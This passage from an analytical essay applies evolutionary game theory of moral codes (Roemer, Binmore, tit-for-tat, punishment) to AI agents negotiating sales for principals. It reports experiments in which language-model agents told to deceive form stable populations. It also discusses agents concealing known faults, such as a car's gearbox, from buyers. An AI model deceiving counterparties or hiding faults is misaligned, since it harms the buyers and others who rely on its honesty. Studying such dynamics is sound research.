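In the economist John Roemer's model, people have selfish goals but reason morally. In his example, fishermen share a lake, and each may change his fishing time, say by 10%, only if he would like all of them to change theirs by the same factor. If everybody fishes and nobody would want such a change in either direction, the result is what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, which avoids overfishing. Ordinary players, called Nash players, consider only what happens if they alone change.

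*Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* (Curry and Roemer, 2012) models competition between Kantian and Nash players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with random pairing. If players can identify each other's type, Kantians cooperate among themselves and defect against Nash players. They never do worse than Nash players and sometimes do better, so they take over. With the payoffs of the two-code example, Kantians who make up a share p of the population average 1 + 2p, and Nash players get 1.

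If players cannot identify each other, Nash players win. In the two-code example, Kantians cooperate as long as they make up at least a third of the population, because cooperating then earns them at least the 1 they would get if everybody defected. Nash players, who always defect, earn 1 more on average, so the Kantians' share falls. Once it is below a third, the Kantians defect too. They then behave and earn the same as Nash players, and their share stops falling.

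Curry and Roemer conclude that the Kantians' success depends on signalling their type. They consider Robson's handshake as a solution, but in these games it works only until Nash players learn the signal.

How far Kantian reasoning spreads also depends on the game. In the abstract of a 2018 talk (Chair Energy and Prosperity, 2018), Roemer says he can characterise which symmetric games with two choices let Kantians drive out Nash players and which let Nash players drive out Kantians, and that both kinds exist. In his book *How We Cooperate* he claimed that Kantians always win in games of pure coordination, where players need only choose the same thing. Laslier (2020) used an explicit model of evolution to show that Kantians do not always drive out selfish players in these games. They could fail to if selfish players have already settled on the better option, because a Kantian among them makes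 the same choice and earns the same.

The universal test's answer can also depend on where an agent starts counting. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show this in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* with two players who contribute to a shared good. Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of the two contributions minus half the square of his own. A selfish player always contributes 1, but the players' combined payoff is highest when each contributes 2.

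In Roemer's usual version, a Kantian imagines scaling both players' entire contributions up or down. When he faces a selfish player who contributes 1, he contributes about 1.62, because he judges his own effort as if the other's would rise and fall with it. The selfish player free-rides, since his contribution does not actually change. In the other version, the Kantian scales only what each player contributes above the selfish level. A selfish player contributes nothing above that level, so scaling leaves his contribution unchanged. The Kantian then sees that extra effort would only make him worse off, and he contributes 1 as well.

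| What the Kantian scales | Two Kantians, each | Kantian facing a selfish player | Selfish player facing a Kantian | Two selfish players, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole contribution | 2 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Only the part above the selfish level | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, a selfish newcomer among Kantians gets 2.12 while they get 2, so it can invade. In the second row it gets 1.5, and the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable. Sloev and Lianos emphasise that the Kantian uses the same test with everybody and does not switch to selfish reasoning with selfish players. That is correct, but he treats a selfish player just as another selfish player would, and the model assumes that players know whom they face. The choice of starting point in the second version therefore makes cooperation conditional.

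So a developer who tells an agent to ask "what if everyone did this?" settles little until the code specifies the baseline. If the baseline is saying nothing about faults, and honesty is an extra that both sides can scale up, the seller's agent will keep quiet about the gearbox when the other side is not forthcoming. If the baseline is full disclosure, the agent will mention the gearbox and sometimes lose money as a result. Impartial reasoning might well favor full disclosure, at least towards a buyer who has no agent, even though the other baseline is the one that survives selection.

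### When agents choose their partners

In all these models, agents do not control whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) instead lets agents choose their partners. An outcome is stable in this model if each pair has an agreement that both sides have reason to keep, and no two agents would both rather leave their partners and deal with each other. Agents may toss a coin to decide who takes which role, so an unequal but efficient arrangement can still be fair on average.

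They find that a purely selfish code can fail because two selfish agents may be unable to sustain an efficient agreement. A purely efficient code, which maximises the total for both sides, can fail because its followers don't mind how that total is divided. If $3,000 is at stake in the car sale, such an agent would accept nothing for its principal as readily as half, and a partial agent would take it all.

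Two kinds of code avoid both problems. Agents with a *morally constrained selfish* code put efficiency first and choose among efficient outcomes by their own payoff. Agents with a *parochial efficient* code maximise the total payoff with their own kind and get no satisfaction from dealing with anybody else. If codes are visible, both do at least as well as any rival, however common or rare the rival is. In the two-code example, no pair can earn more than 6 in total. Agents that always find each other and split the 6 equally get 3 each, so agents with another code cannot average more than 3.

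The morally constrained selfish code is a fairly good model of limited loyalty. Under it, a seller's agent first finds the deal that is best for the two sides together, and only then gets as much of the gain as it can for the seller. It requires no bias against outsiders, and it survives competition where everyone can see everyone else's code.

This changes when codes are hidden, because an agent that proposes an efficient deal to a stranger risks that the stranger follows a different code and will take advantage. Wang and Wu show that morally constrained selfish agents can then remain stuck in bad matches and earn less than a rival. The parochial code avoids this problem because its followers gain nothing from outsiders, so the risk of meeting an impostor doesn't deter them from looking for each other. When agents see only public labels, such as a developer's name, and know how common each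 code is under each label, every stable outcome has agents dealing only with others under the same label. Play is efficient under any label that may include parochial agents.

So partner choice can support an efficient code even among agents that cannot read each other's codes, which is impossible under the theorem on hidden codes and in Curry and Roemer's model. But the code that survives is impartial only among insiders. The model does not determine whether the code's followers would be honest with an outsider or cheat him, because they are indifferent to what happens in such a meeting, and in a stable outcome no such meetings take place. Followers of a parochial code may therefore treat outsiders decently, but selection does not favor their doing so.

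The result describes where a frictionless market would end up, not how it would get there, and it assumes that partners are free to leave. A used-car buyer who wants one particular car, for example, has little choice about whose agent he deals with. "At least as well" also allows a tie, so a code that was equally efficient among its own followers but fair to outsiders could coexist with the parochial one.

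Other work gives some support to wider concern. Wang and Wu cite a 2026 paper by Michelle Avataneo in which agents can adjust their conduct to the partner's type. Universalism does better than particularism, which treats different people differently, when agents are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and worse when they are likely to. If this carries over, one-off sales between strangers would favour universal codes more than long business relationships would. Wang and Wu also cite Jonathan Newton's 2017 model, in which the degree of assortment evolves. Kantian goals can prevail, but in combination with a parochial rule for choosing partners.

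### Loyalty and the other moral foundations

A single scale from selfish to impartial may be too simple for a moral code. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, holds that people judge conduct by care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) models each of these as a bonus that an agent adds to its material payoff in games with two players and two choices. Players meet at random and see each other's preferences, and material payoffs determine which bonuses spread.

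All five foundations can be evolutionarily stable, though not in every game. Fairness is stable in every type of game, but care is not. The five together cover all the stable behaviour in nearly all these games, and so does either of two pairs of foundations. A stable foundation does not necessarily make people better off. But fairness alone or loyalty alone would be enough for a stable code to achieve every possible improvement over self-interested play.

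Avataneo and colleagues define loyalty as a wish to help the other player if he does what would be best for everyone to do, and to hurt him if he does not. This is quite different from an agent's loyalty to its principal. They want to separate good loyalty from blind loyalty, and they compare the good kind to that of an employee who reports an employer for breaking the law, whom nobody would call disloyal. They admit that in many contexts loyalty more naturally means kindness to one's own group and spite towards others, but their model has no groups.

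In the two-code example, this loyalty gives an agent a bonus for being impartial to an impartial agent or partial to a partial one. Fairness gives the same bonuses, because both sides get equal amounts in those outcomes. Care gives a bonus for being impartial to either kind of agent, since that always leaves the other side better off. If the bonus for being impartial to a partial agent is large enough, a caring agent will be impartial to partial agents and get 0 each time it meets one. Authority, which Avataneo and colleagues define as a taste for being ahead, rewards being partial to everyone.

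They also study moral overdrive, in which the moral bonus completely outweighs material payoffs. Overdrive can be stable in some games, but it is never both stable and better for people than self-interested play. The two-code example suggests why. A loyal agent needs a bonus of at least 1 to resist the temptation to get 4 instead of 3 from an impartial partner. With a bonus of exactly 1, it will be impartial only if its partner always is. Now suppose the bonus is 10, and there is none for being partial to a partial agent. The loyal agent will then stay impartial toward a partner that is partial 90% of the time, because the bonus it gets the other 10% of the time is so large. That partner averages 3.9, while loyal agents get 3 from each other and only 0.3 from the partner, so agents like the partner can invade.

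## Binmore on self-policing codes, reciprocity and punishment

In most of the models so far, two agents meet only once. But agents that buy, sell and book for companies will often deal with the same partners for years, and one that expects to see a partner next week has something to lose by cheating today. The economist Ken Binmore has built a theory of morality on this fact. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) describes a society's moral code as a set of shared understandings that let people coordinate. He argues that these understandings last only if they form a Nash equilibrium, since "only equilibria are self-policing". Otherwise, some people would gain by breaking the code and others would copy them.

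Binmore applies the same reasoning to laws, because judges and police officers have interests too, and a law decays if its enforcers do better by neglecting it. A marketplace that promised to ban dishonest agents would face a similar problem, because it would earn its fees from the developers it had to ban.

In the two-code example, where agents meet once, only universal partiality passes Binmore's test. But he thinks the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a bad model of human life, because no game is less favorable to cooperation, and a species whose members interacted only in that way would never have become social.

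### What repeated dealings allow

According to the folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, players can sustain almost any outcome as an equilibrium if they expect to go on meeting indefinitely, care enough about the future and can see what the others do. The outcome must give each player more on average than they could secure if the others did their worst. In the two-code example that minimum is 1, because the worst the other agent can do is to be partial, and the best reply is to be partial too. The agents can sustain a pattern that gives both of them more than 1 on average if each threatens to be partial for ever once the other departs from it.

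Mutual impartiality, at 3 each, is one of these outcomes. But if one agent is always impartial and its partner is impartial only in every second meeting, the first averages 1.5 per meeting and the second 3.5. If another meeting is at least about 77% likely each time, the first agent does better to accept this than to rebel and get 1 from then on. Universal partiality also remains an equilibrium. So an impartial code could be self-policing, but a lopsided code could be too.

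Restricting the choice to efficient outcomes, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, still leaves both the equal pattern and the lopsided one. Binmore therefore complains that the fuss about clever cooperative strategies distracts from the real difficulty of explaining how people settle on one equilibrium out of so many.

The Antwerp diamond market does use the threat of permanent exclusion. Its traders hand each other stones to examine without a written contract, and the market shuts out anyone they suspect of cheating. Binmore observes that among people who see each other every day, punishments are usually much milder, such as a cooler greeting, because the next offender may be oneself or a friend.

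The theorem's assumption that players can see what others do may be the hardest to meet in the car sale. A buyer may not discover the faulty gearbox for months, and may never learn whether the seller's agent knew about it.

### Utilitarian with an enforcer, egalitarian without one

Binmore believes that fairness norms evolved as a way to choose among equilibria, and he suspects that they began with sharing food. Vampire bats die after a few nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often share with a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one, that has helped it before. Two human foragers who share food are insuring each other, since neither knows in advance which of them will find it. Binmore thinks it was a small step from there to imagining oneself in another person's place. The philosopher John Rawls made such an exercise famous as the original position, in which people choose the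 rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it.

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used this device but drew different conclusions. Harsanyi held that people behind the veil would choose the rules with the highest total welfare, since each might turn out to be anybody. Rawls held that they would give priority to the worst-off. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, thinks Harsanyi reasoned better, because Rawls escaped the utilitarian conclusion only by rejecting the standard theory of decision under risk. Both assumed that people would keep the bargain once they learned who they were. Harsanyi relied on moral commitment and Rawls on a natural duty to comply with just institutions. Binmore objects that nobody is entitled to invent a means of enforcing the bargain.

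Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reproduces an example of Binmore's that shows what is at stake. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, which they value differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. These are five of the places:

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Total | Adam's gain from meeting | Eve's gain from meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
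| 5 | 22 | 30 | 52 | 18 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 52 | 40 | 6 |

Behind the veil, with an even chance of being Adam or Eve, each would expect 29 from place 8 and 27 from place 6, so they would agree on place 8. If an outside power held them to it, the result would be utilitarian. Without such a power, Eve discovers that she has 18 when she could have had 26, and she has every reason to reopen the bargain. Binmore lets anybody who dislikes the result demand a fresh start. He argues that only egalitarian deals survive, in which both sides gain equally from the starting point, as they do at place 6.

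Whether two gains count as equal depends on how people compare one person's gains with another's. Binmore gives each person a number called a social index, and his egalitarian rule makes gains proportional to it. People pick up these indices by imitating those they admire. He expects the indices to drift over the years until the fair outcome is the one Adam and Eve would reach by bargaining openly with whatever power they have. In the example, that outcome is place 7, where the product of the two gains is largest. Adam's index would by then have risen to one and a half times Eve's.

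An impartial code, chosen because its general acceptance would be best with everybody's interests counted equally, would send Adam and Eve to place 8. If nobody could enforce that code, Eve's developer would do better with one that required place 6. The two-code example has no such conflict. An outcome of 3 each gives both the largest total and an equal split, so repeated dealings can support it. Problems arise when one side regularly loses more than it gains under the best code.

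The drift towards bargaining power also hurts weaker parties. A norm that developers regard as fair might come to reflect which of them has the stronger model. And a car buyer who bargains in person, once, can't threaten to retaliate, so the folk theorem doesn't protect him.

Developers can't solve the problem by announcing good intentions. In Binmore's version of the Stag Hunt, a hunter who hunts hares gets 3 if his partner goes after the stag and 2 if she doesn't. He wants her to go after the stag whatever he plans to do, so she can't infer his plans from his assurances. Similarly, a developer that publishes a generous code benefits from its rivals' generosity whether or not its own agents follow it.

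### How tit-for-tat holds out and how it weakens

Tit-for-tat is impartial in the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the other agent did last time. Suppose that after every meeting the same two agents meet again with probability d. Two agents that play tit-for-tat get 3 each time. A constantly partial agent gets 4 from tit-for-tat in the first meeting and 1 in every later one, so it gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each later meeting. The expected number of later meetings is d/(1 − d). Tit-for-tat therefore does better if

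2d/(1 − d) > 1, or d > 1/3.

An agent that alternates between partial and impartial conduct also does worse than tit-for-tat when d, the chance that the favour comes back, is above one third. The impartial code had the same threshold for r under Skyrms's correlated pairing.

Repetition differs from correlation in that a few reciprocators cannot always spread. A reciprocator gets 0 in its first meeting with a constantly partial agent and 1 in each later meeting, so it needs to meet other reciprocators to recover the loss. It does better than the partial agents only if reciprocators make up more than (1 − d)/(2d) of the population. This threshold is half if d is 0.5 and about 6% if d is 0.9.

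The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who made tit-for-tat famous, claimed that it was stable once established. Binmore and others showed that it is only neutrally stable. Jiborn uses the payoffs of the two-code example to explain that if everybody reciprocates, unconditionally impartial agents earn exactly as much and can spread by neutral drift. Once there are enough of them, constantly partial agents can exploit them.

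How bad this is depends on how long relationships last. A partial newcomer averages 4 per meeting with unconditionally impartial agents and 4 − 3d with reciprocators, while both kinds of impartial agent average 3. The newcomer does better than they do when reciprocators make up less than 1/(3d) of the population. But once partial agents appear, reciprocators do better than unconditionally impartial agents, because reciprocators stop cooperating with partial agents. Under the replicator equation, the reciprocators' share rises whenever it is above (1 − d)/(2d), whatever the mix of the other two types.

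| Chance of another meeting | Share of reciprocators below which partial agents start to grow | Share of reciprocators below which the better code collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 6% |

So if agents can expect about ten meetings with each partner, partial agents cannot spread until nearly two thirds of the population has become unconditionally kind. Even then they spread only for a while, because as they reduce the share of kind agents, the reciprocators multiply and the partial agents die out. Collapse follows only if chance has almost eliminated the reciprocators. With two meetings per partner on average, the population can tolerate a much smaller share of unconditionally kind agents.

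Universal partiality isn't strictly stable either. If nobody ever does a favour, an agent that starts out partial but will return favours behaves like one that is always partial. Such agents can spread by chance, and tit-for-tat can then invade. Jiborn therefore expects populations to swing between cooperation and non-cooperation.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that the difficulty is general. A pure strategy leaves nothing to chance, so two agents that follow the same one always go through the same sequence of moves and never encounter many other situations. A rival strategy that differs only in what it would do in those situations earns the same as they do, so selection does not act against it.

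A steady supply of offenders can give reciprocators a small advantage over unconditionally impartial agents. Jiborn argues that in any large population some people will always be trying out other ways of behaving, and a few of them will be trying constant partiality. Those few do badly among reciprocators and soon give up, but others take their place. Unconditionally impartial agents lose a little each time they meet one. If 2% of agents are constantly partial and d is 0.9, the reciprocators' advantage is about 0.02 per meeting.

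Jiborn left open whether this pressure could eliminate the unconditionally kind, but thought it probable that some would remain. In the two-code example, some do. If agents occasionally switch to one of the three codes at random and otherwise follow the replicator equation, then at d = 0.9 the population settles at about 64% reciprocators and 36% unconditionally impartial agents, with very few partial ones. The reciprocators' share is well above the 37% below which partial agents would begin to grow.

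Mistakes have a similar effect, because they make every situation occur sooner or later. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that when individuals always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit-for-tat fails this condition. If one of two tit-for-tat agents is partial by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and each agent's payoff alternates between 4 and 0 until one of them makes another mistake or their dealings end. If d is above one third, the injured agent would do better to overlook the offence. A reciprocal code ought therefore to forgive under the same conditions that make reciprocity worthwhile.

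Jiborn's other model concerns people who never meet the same partner twice but know something of each other's reputations. In each meeting, one person can help the other at some loss to themselves. Whoever fails to help a person in good standing may lose their own good standing, and with it the help they would have received next time. Suppose the helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3. Four dealings out of five are visible, meaning that a refusal has a 90% chance of becoming known, and the fifth is hidden, with only a 10% chance. If everybody helps only in the visible dealings, good standing is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 next time. Someone who refuses saves 1 but loses an average of 2.16 in a visible dealing and only 0.24 in a hidden one. People therefore help only in the visible dealings.

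Jiborn argues that this cheating keeps the arrangement stable. It leaves a few people in bad standing, so those who check reputations do better than those who help everyone. If the community relaxed its norm and stopped condemning the hidden refusals, there would be no more offenders, unconditional helpers would spread by drift, and exploiters would then move in. Perfect surveillance would have the same result. Jiborn concludes that strict norms with partial compliance may be the best that reciprocity can achieve.

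The model assumes that information about reputations is free and reliable, and it leaves out the harm that hidden dealings do to their victims. A market operator could also supply offenders more easily by sending out a few test agents that behave badly on purpose, so that codes which never check do worse.

### Suckers, cheats and grudgers

In *The Law of the Jungle*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1978) drew a moral from the same kind of model, using an example from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Birds of one species carry dangerous ticks and can't remove those on top of their own heads. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it. "Cheats" accept grooming and never return it. "Grudgers" groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but never again groom a bird that has cheated them.

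In a population of only suckers and cheats, the cheats take over, even if every member then dies of ticks. With grudgers present, there are two stable outcomes, all cheats or all grudgers. If the grudgers start above a critical share, the cheats first wipe out the suckers and then die out for lack of victims.

Mackie compares suckers to saints. He regards the advice of Socrates and Jesus to return good for evil as roughly the sucker's strategy. Suckers sustain the cheats and so endanger the grudgers' healthier way of life, which Mackie takes as fresh support for Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. He cautions that no argument leads directly from what animals do to what people ought to do. He also sees little practical danger, because thoroughgoing saints are still rare after two thousand years of such preaching.

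Midgley objected in her 1979 reply, *Gene-juggling*, that no such creatures exist. Birds and mammals groom their friends and relations, and an animal that helped everything in sight would be ill. She added that Socrates and Jesus did not tell anybody to be equally helpful to everyone, but were talking about how to treat enemies, which is a narrower and much harder question. Midgley also doubted that grudgers would make good company, since a community that never forgave a lapse would be terribly insecure. Jane Goodall had seen that chimpanzees, by contrast, often approach their aggressor after an attack and beg for reassurance, which the aggressor usually gives.

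Midgley's point about animals matters little for designed agents. No bird grooms every bird that approaches it, but a developer could easily write a code that made an agent equally accommodating to everybody, such as one that reveals its principal's lowest price to any buyer who asks. Her point about forgiveness is stronger. When mistakes happen, agents whose code has them overlook a single offence but resist repeated ones do better with each other than agents that retaliate every time do with each other.

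Mackie's argument is also weaker if relationships last. In the two-code example, the share of reciprocators needed for recovery is the same whether the other agents are kind or partial. Unconditionally kind agents do harm by taking the place of reciprocators and allowing temporary outbreaks of cheating. But at d = 0.9 they can make up 90% of the population without giving the partial agents a lasting victory. They are much more dangerous in short relationships.

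### Who pays for punishment

A reciprocator punishes by ceasing to help, which saves it money. Other punishments use up the punisher's resources, such as the time it takes to document a lie and report it to a marketplace. Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert (2006), in *The Evolution of Moral Codes of Behavior*, study such punishments in a model whose main example again has the payoffs of the two-code example. An agent has a way of behaving and a moral code, which is the set of actions it will punish. In the example, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the punished agent's payoff by 2.

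If everybody is impartial and punishes partiality, a partial newcomer gets 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 3, so the code is an equilibrium even among agents that meet only once. But an impartial agent that never punishes does just as well when there is nobody to punish, and better when there is, because punishing lowers the punisher's payoff. If only a share s of the agents punish, a rare partial agent gets 4 − 2s, which exceeds 3 once s falls below one half.

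The steady trickle of offenders that protects reciprocity makes costly punishment even harder to sustain. Against a partial agent, a reciprocator that stops cooperating gets 1, while an unconditionally impartial agent gets 0, so offenders select for reciprocity. They select against costly punishment because a punisher gets −1, while an impartial agent that doesn't punish gets 0.

One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in 1992 that if people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, cooperation can be stable in large groups once established, but so can almost any other behavior. For example, used-car dealers could shut out any agent that mentions a fault, and any dealer that keeps trading with that agent. Nobody would gain by being the first to speak up, so the partial code would be as stable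 as an honest one.

So something else has to determine which rules people punish. Binmore's answer is fairness, though he also gives a role to competition between groups. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises this part of his theory as the claim that efficient conventions tend to predominate among stable ones because groups compete and cultures transmit them.

Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert include such competition in their model, but not the punishment of those who fail to punish. The model has many societies, whose members move towards strategies that do better within their own society and occasionally try something at random. From time to time two societies fight, and only the stronger can win, usually the one with the higher average payoff. A copy of the winner then replaces the loser, member for member. Codes that punish can evolve and make societies better off, depending on how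 effective the sanctions are and how many societies there are compared with the number of members in each. Moral codes don't survive without conflict between societies.

Codes that reward good conduct never evolve in the model, probably because giving a reward lowers the giver's payoff every time, while making a threat doesn't as long as the threat works. Suppose that all agents are impartial and reward each other for it, with the giver losing 1 and the receiver gaining 2. Each gets 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. An agent that stays impartial but gives no rewards gets 5, so rewarding dies out and impartiality loses its support. Bonuses for honest dealing would therefore be a poor foundation for a code unless somebody outside the competition paid for them.

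Kuzmics and Rodriguez-Sickert also prove the No Hypocrisy Lemma. If all members of a society use the same strategy or the same mix of strategies, and nobody could gain by changing, then nobody does anything that they or anyone else in the society would punish. This differs from Jiborn's organised hypocrisy because, in Jiborn's model, many offences stay hidden and people save money when they punish an offender by refusing to help.

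For AI agents, the competing societies could be marketplaces, each with its own rules and sanctions. Customers would leave a marketplace full of liars, and new marketplaces would copy the rules of successful ones. This seems a more promising way to protect an impartial code than competition between single developers, because a marketplace gets 3 per agent under the better code and 1 under the worse. But a marketplace's success depends on how well its own customers do, so it could enforce honesty among its members and still let its agents cheat outsiders.

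### Objections to Binmore

When Binmore gave *The Origins of Fair Play* as a lecture at the British Academy, the economist Robert Sugden replied that the original position plays no part in most of the conventions it is supposed to explain. At a crossroads, the driver who arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they call breaking it unfair because it harms them. They don't need to imagine a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. Sugden suggests that the rule spread because it is easy to learn and simple to use in many situations. He thinks Binmore has tried to explain a morality for ideally rational agents instead of people's actual norms. Binmore answered that he also believes in gradual cultural evolution, but that Rawls and Harsanyi had found something real about how human fairness works.

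If Sugden is right, we have less reason to expect unenforced codes to be egalitarian and more reason to expect simple ones to win. That could help or harm an impartial code, depending on how simple it is. "Disclose any fault you know of" is easy to learn and to check, but a rule to weigh both sides' interests would be neither.

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, presents Binmore with a dilemma about monitoring. Binmore's foragers care only about themselves and their kin, and keep to the rules because others are watching. If others saw nearly everything they did, a sense of justice would have been useless, since they could have bargained according to their strength. If much of what they did went unseen, a forager who found honey in the forest could have eaten it secretly, and a good deal of cooperation would have collapsed. Seabright concludes that people must have evolved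 a genuine disposition to repay kindness and resent cheating, even when doing so doesn't benefit them. A small amount of this disposition supports much more cooperation, because others then find it worthwhile to behave as if they shared it.

The dilemma is serious for Binmore's history of the human species but less so for his claim that codes have to be equilibria, because a genuine disposition to reciprocate can be part of an equilibrium if others can recognise it.

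Seabright also points out that Hume's advice to make institutions proof against knaves could mean that they must work even if everyone is a knave, or only that they must withstand invasion by a few. He believes that courts and police forces can withstand a few knaves, because an officer who would take a bribe is afraid of coming before a judge who wouldn't, but that they would fail if everyone were a knave. An industry with mostly honest developers could likewise maintain its code with modest enforcement that would be hopeless if they all cheated. Seabright also cites some evidence that raising the penalties for tax evasion can reduce compliance, because honest taxpayers take it as a sign that many others are cheating.

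Ślepowroński grants Binmore's account of how fairness evolved but asks whether it supports Binmore's hope of applying fairness norms to large social questions. Binmore warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies. Large societies also coordinate in other ways, such as through hierarchies and market prices, and Binmore hardly compares these with fairness. The warning about small groups also applies to developers. A handful of them might sustain a norm by watching each other closely, but that is little evidence that the norm would hold in a market where thousands of businesses each adapt an agent to their own purposes.

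A utilitarian could also reply to Binmore that people's own guilt might enforce a utilitarian bargain. Human nature may be flexible enough for a culture to raise people who feel intense guilt when they cheat. For them, keeping the bargain would be an equilibrium even without outside enforcement, because their guilt would outweigh the gains from cheating. Binmore doubts that evolution would preserve such a commitment.

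The idea is easier to carry out in software, because training can give an agent something that works like a conscience, and the agent may then keep its code when no one is watching. But it is also less useful in one way, because the developer decides what that conscience forbids and can revise it when a rival's agents get better deals. The code would still need developers who have reason to keep it.

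## Experiments on competing codes, with people and with AI agents

Whether developers have reason to keep an impartial code depends on what the code earns, and the payoffs in the two-code example are assumptions. Since 2025 researchers have measured what people and AI agents earn when several ways of behaving compete in repeated games, races and simulated societies. Few of them asked whether an established code could keep a new one from spreading, so some answers here come from applying Maynard Smith's conditions to their published payoffs.

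### A constraint that others can see

The most definite prediction about AI comes from Ao and Wu's theoretical model, which has no data, in which a moral AI that can only cooperate exposes its users to exploitation. If the payoffs are the same as before and 40% of people are conditional cooperators, there are too few of them to cooperate without AI, so everybody would defect and get 1.

Once the moral AI is available, 62.5% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The rest keep the unconstrained AI, which lets them cooperate with anyone who has visibly committed and defect against everyone else. Selfish people avoid the moral AI because it would stop them from taking 4 from its users.

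| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average material payoff | Average payoff to selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62.5% | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 41.7% | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first everybody gains from the moral AI, but the selfish gain most, so they spread until conditional cooperators are down to 20%, half their initial share. At that point nobody uses the moral AI and everybody defects again.

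Ao and Wu then let each player see the other's AI only some of the time. An unseen moral AI still constrains its user but can't induce the other player to cooperate, so it benefits its user less. If players see each other's AI in 80% of meetings, people stop using the moral AI when the share of conditional cooperators falls to 25%. That threshold rises to 40% if they see it in only half of meetings. Poor visibility therefore reduces cooperation but preserves more conditional cooperators, because selfish players find fewer committed users to exploit.

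A constraint that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. Suppose it fails in 10% of meetings and the other side can't tell when. Conditional cooperators still respond to the label by cooperating. A user whose constraint has failed can defect, and he will want to when most of the people he meets are selfish. This makes the unreliable AI slightly more attractive than a perfect one, and people go on using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to 18.75%. The result holds only for failure rates below 25% with these payoffs, but it means that users would rather have a promise that others trust and that they themselves can occasionally break.

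The right to refuse a deal matters more. If a refusal leaves each side with 2, a newcomer with an unconstrained AI gets 2 when moral-AI users turn it away, while those users get 3 from each other, so unconstrained AIs can't spread. But selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium of the model, and whenever conditional cooperators make up more than 40% of the population, there are also equilibria in which selfish people do strictly better. If a refusal leaves each side with only 0.5, less than they would get from mutual defection, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up between 10% and 17% of the population, a range in which nobody uses the moral AI in the basic model.

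Refusal can also become less common over time, much as costly punishment can. While everybody uses the moral AI, there is nobody to refuse, so users who would accept anybody do just as well and can spread by neutral drift. Once fewer than half of the population would still refuse, an unconstrained newcomer gets an average payoff above 3 and can invade.

### Agents that read each other's programs

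A label such as "moral AI" is only as reliable as whoever issues it, so agents could instead show each other their programs. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program might, for example, be impartial if the other text is identical to its own and partial otherwise. In the two-code example, two copies of this program get 3 each, while any other program gets at most 1 from them. The program is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though the agents meet only once. Like Robson's secret handshake, it lets cooperators recognise each other, but a newcomer can fake this signal only by copying the whole program, including its conduct. The program is also extremely clannish, because it treats even a program that differs by one comma as an outsider.

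Real agents would have to judge programs that differ from their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model judged about 88% of them correctly, and about 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Even at the higher accuracy, an agent would misjudge about one partner in eight and so would sometimes trust the wrong one.

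Agents built on a single model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds they saw the opponent's program and could rewrite their own. One type of agent was told to maximise its payoff, a second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anybody, and a third to deceive where that helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

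Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from ten runs of each pairing into the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers take over from every starting mix, so the cooperative type has no invasion barrier against them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents is stable, and so is a population of deceptive ones. This resembles the Stag Hunt, where the starting mix decides the outcome. They suggest that cooperation lasts in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to program.

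The study calculated its population results from games between pairs of agents, in which no agent switched to the instructions of a more successful type. Each pairing had only ten runs, and a modest error in one payoff could change which states are stable. The agents also made less use of the open code than the set-up allowed. Their programs inspected the opponent's text most in the first of the ten stages and later relied mainly on the record of play, as ordinary reciprocators do.

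### Companies in a race

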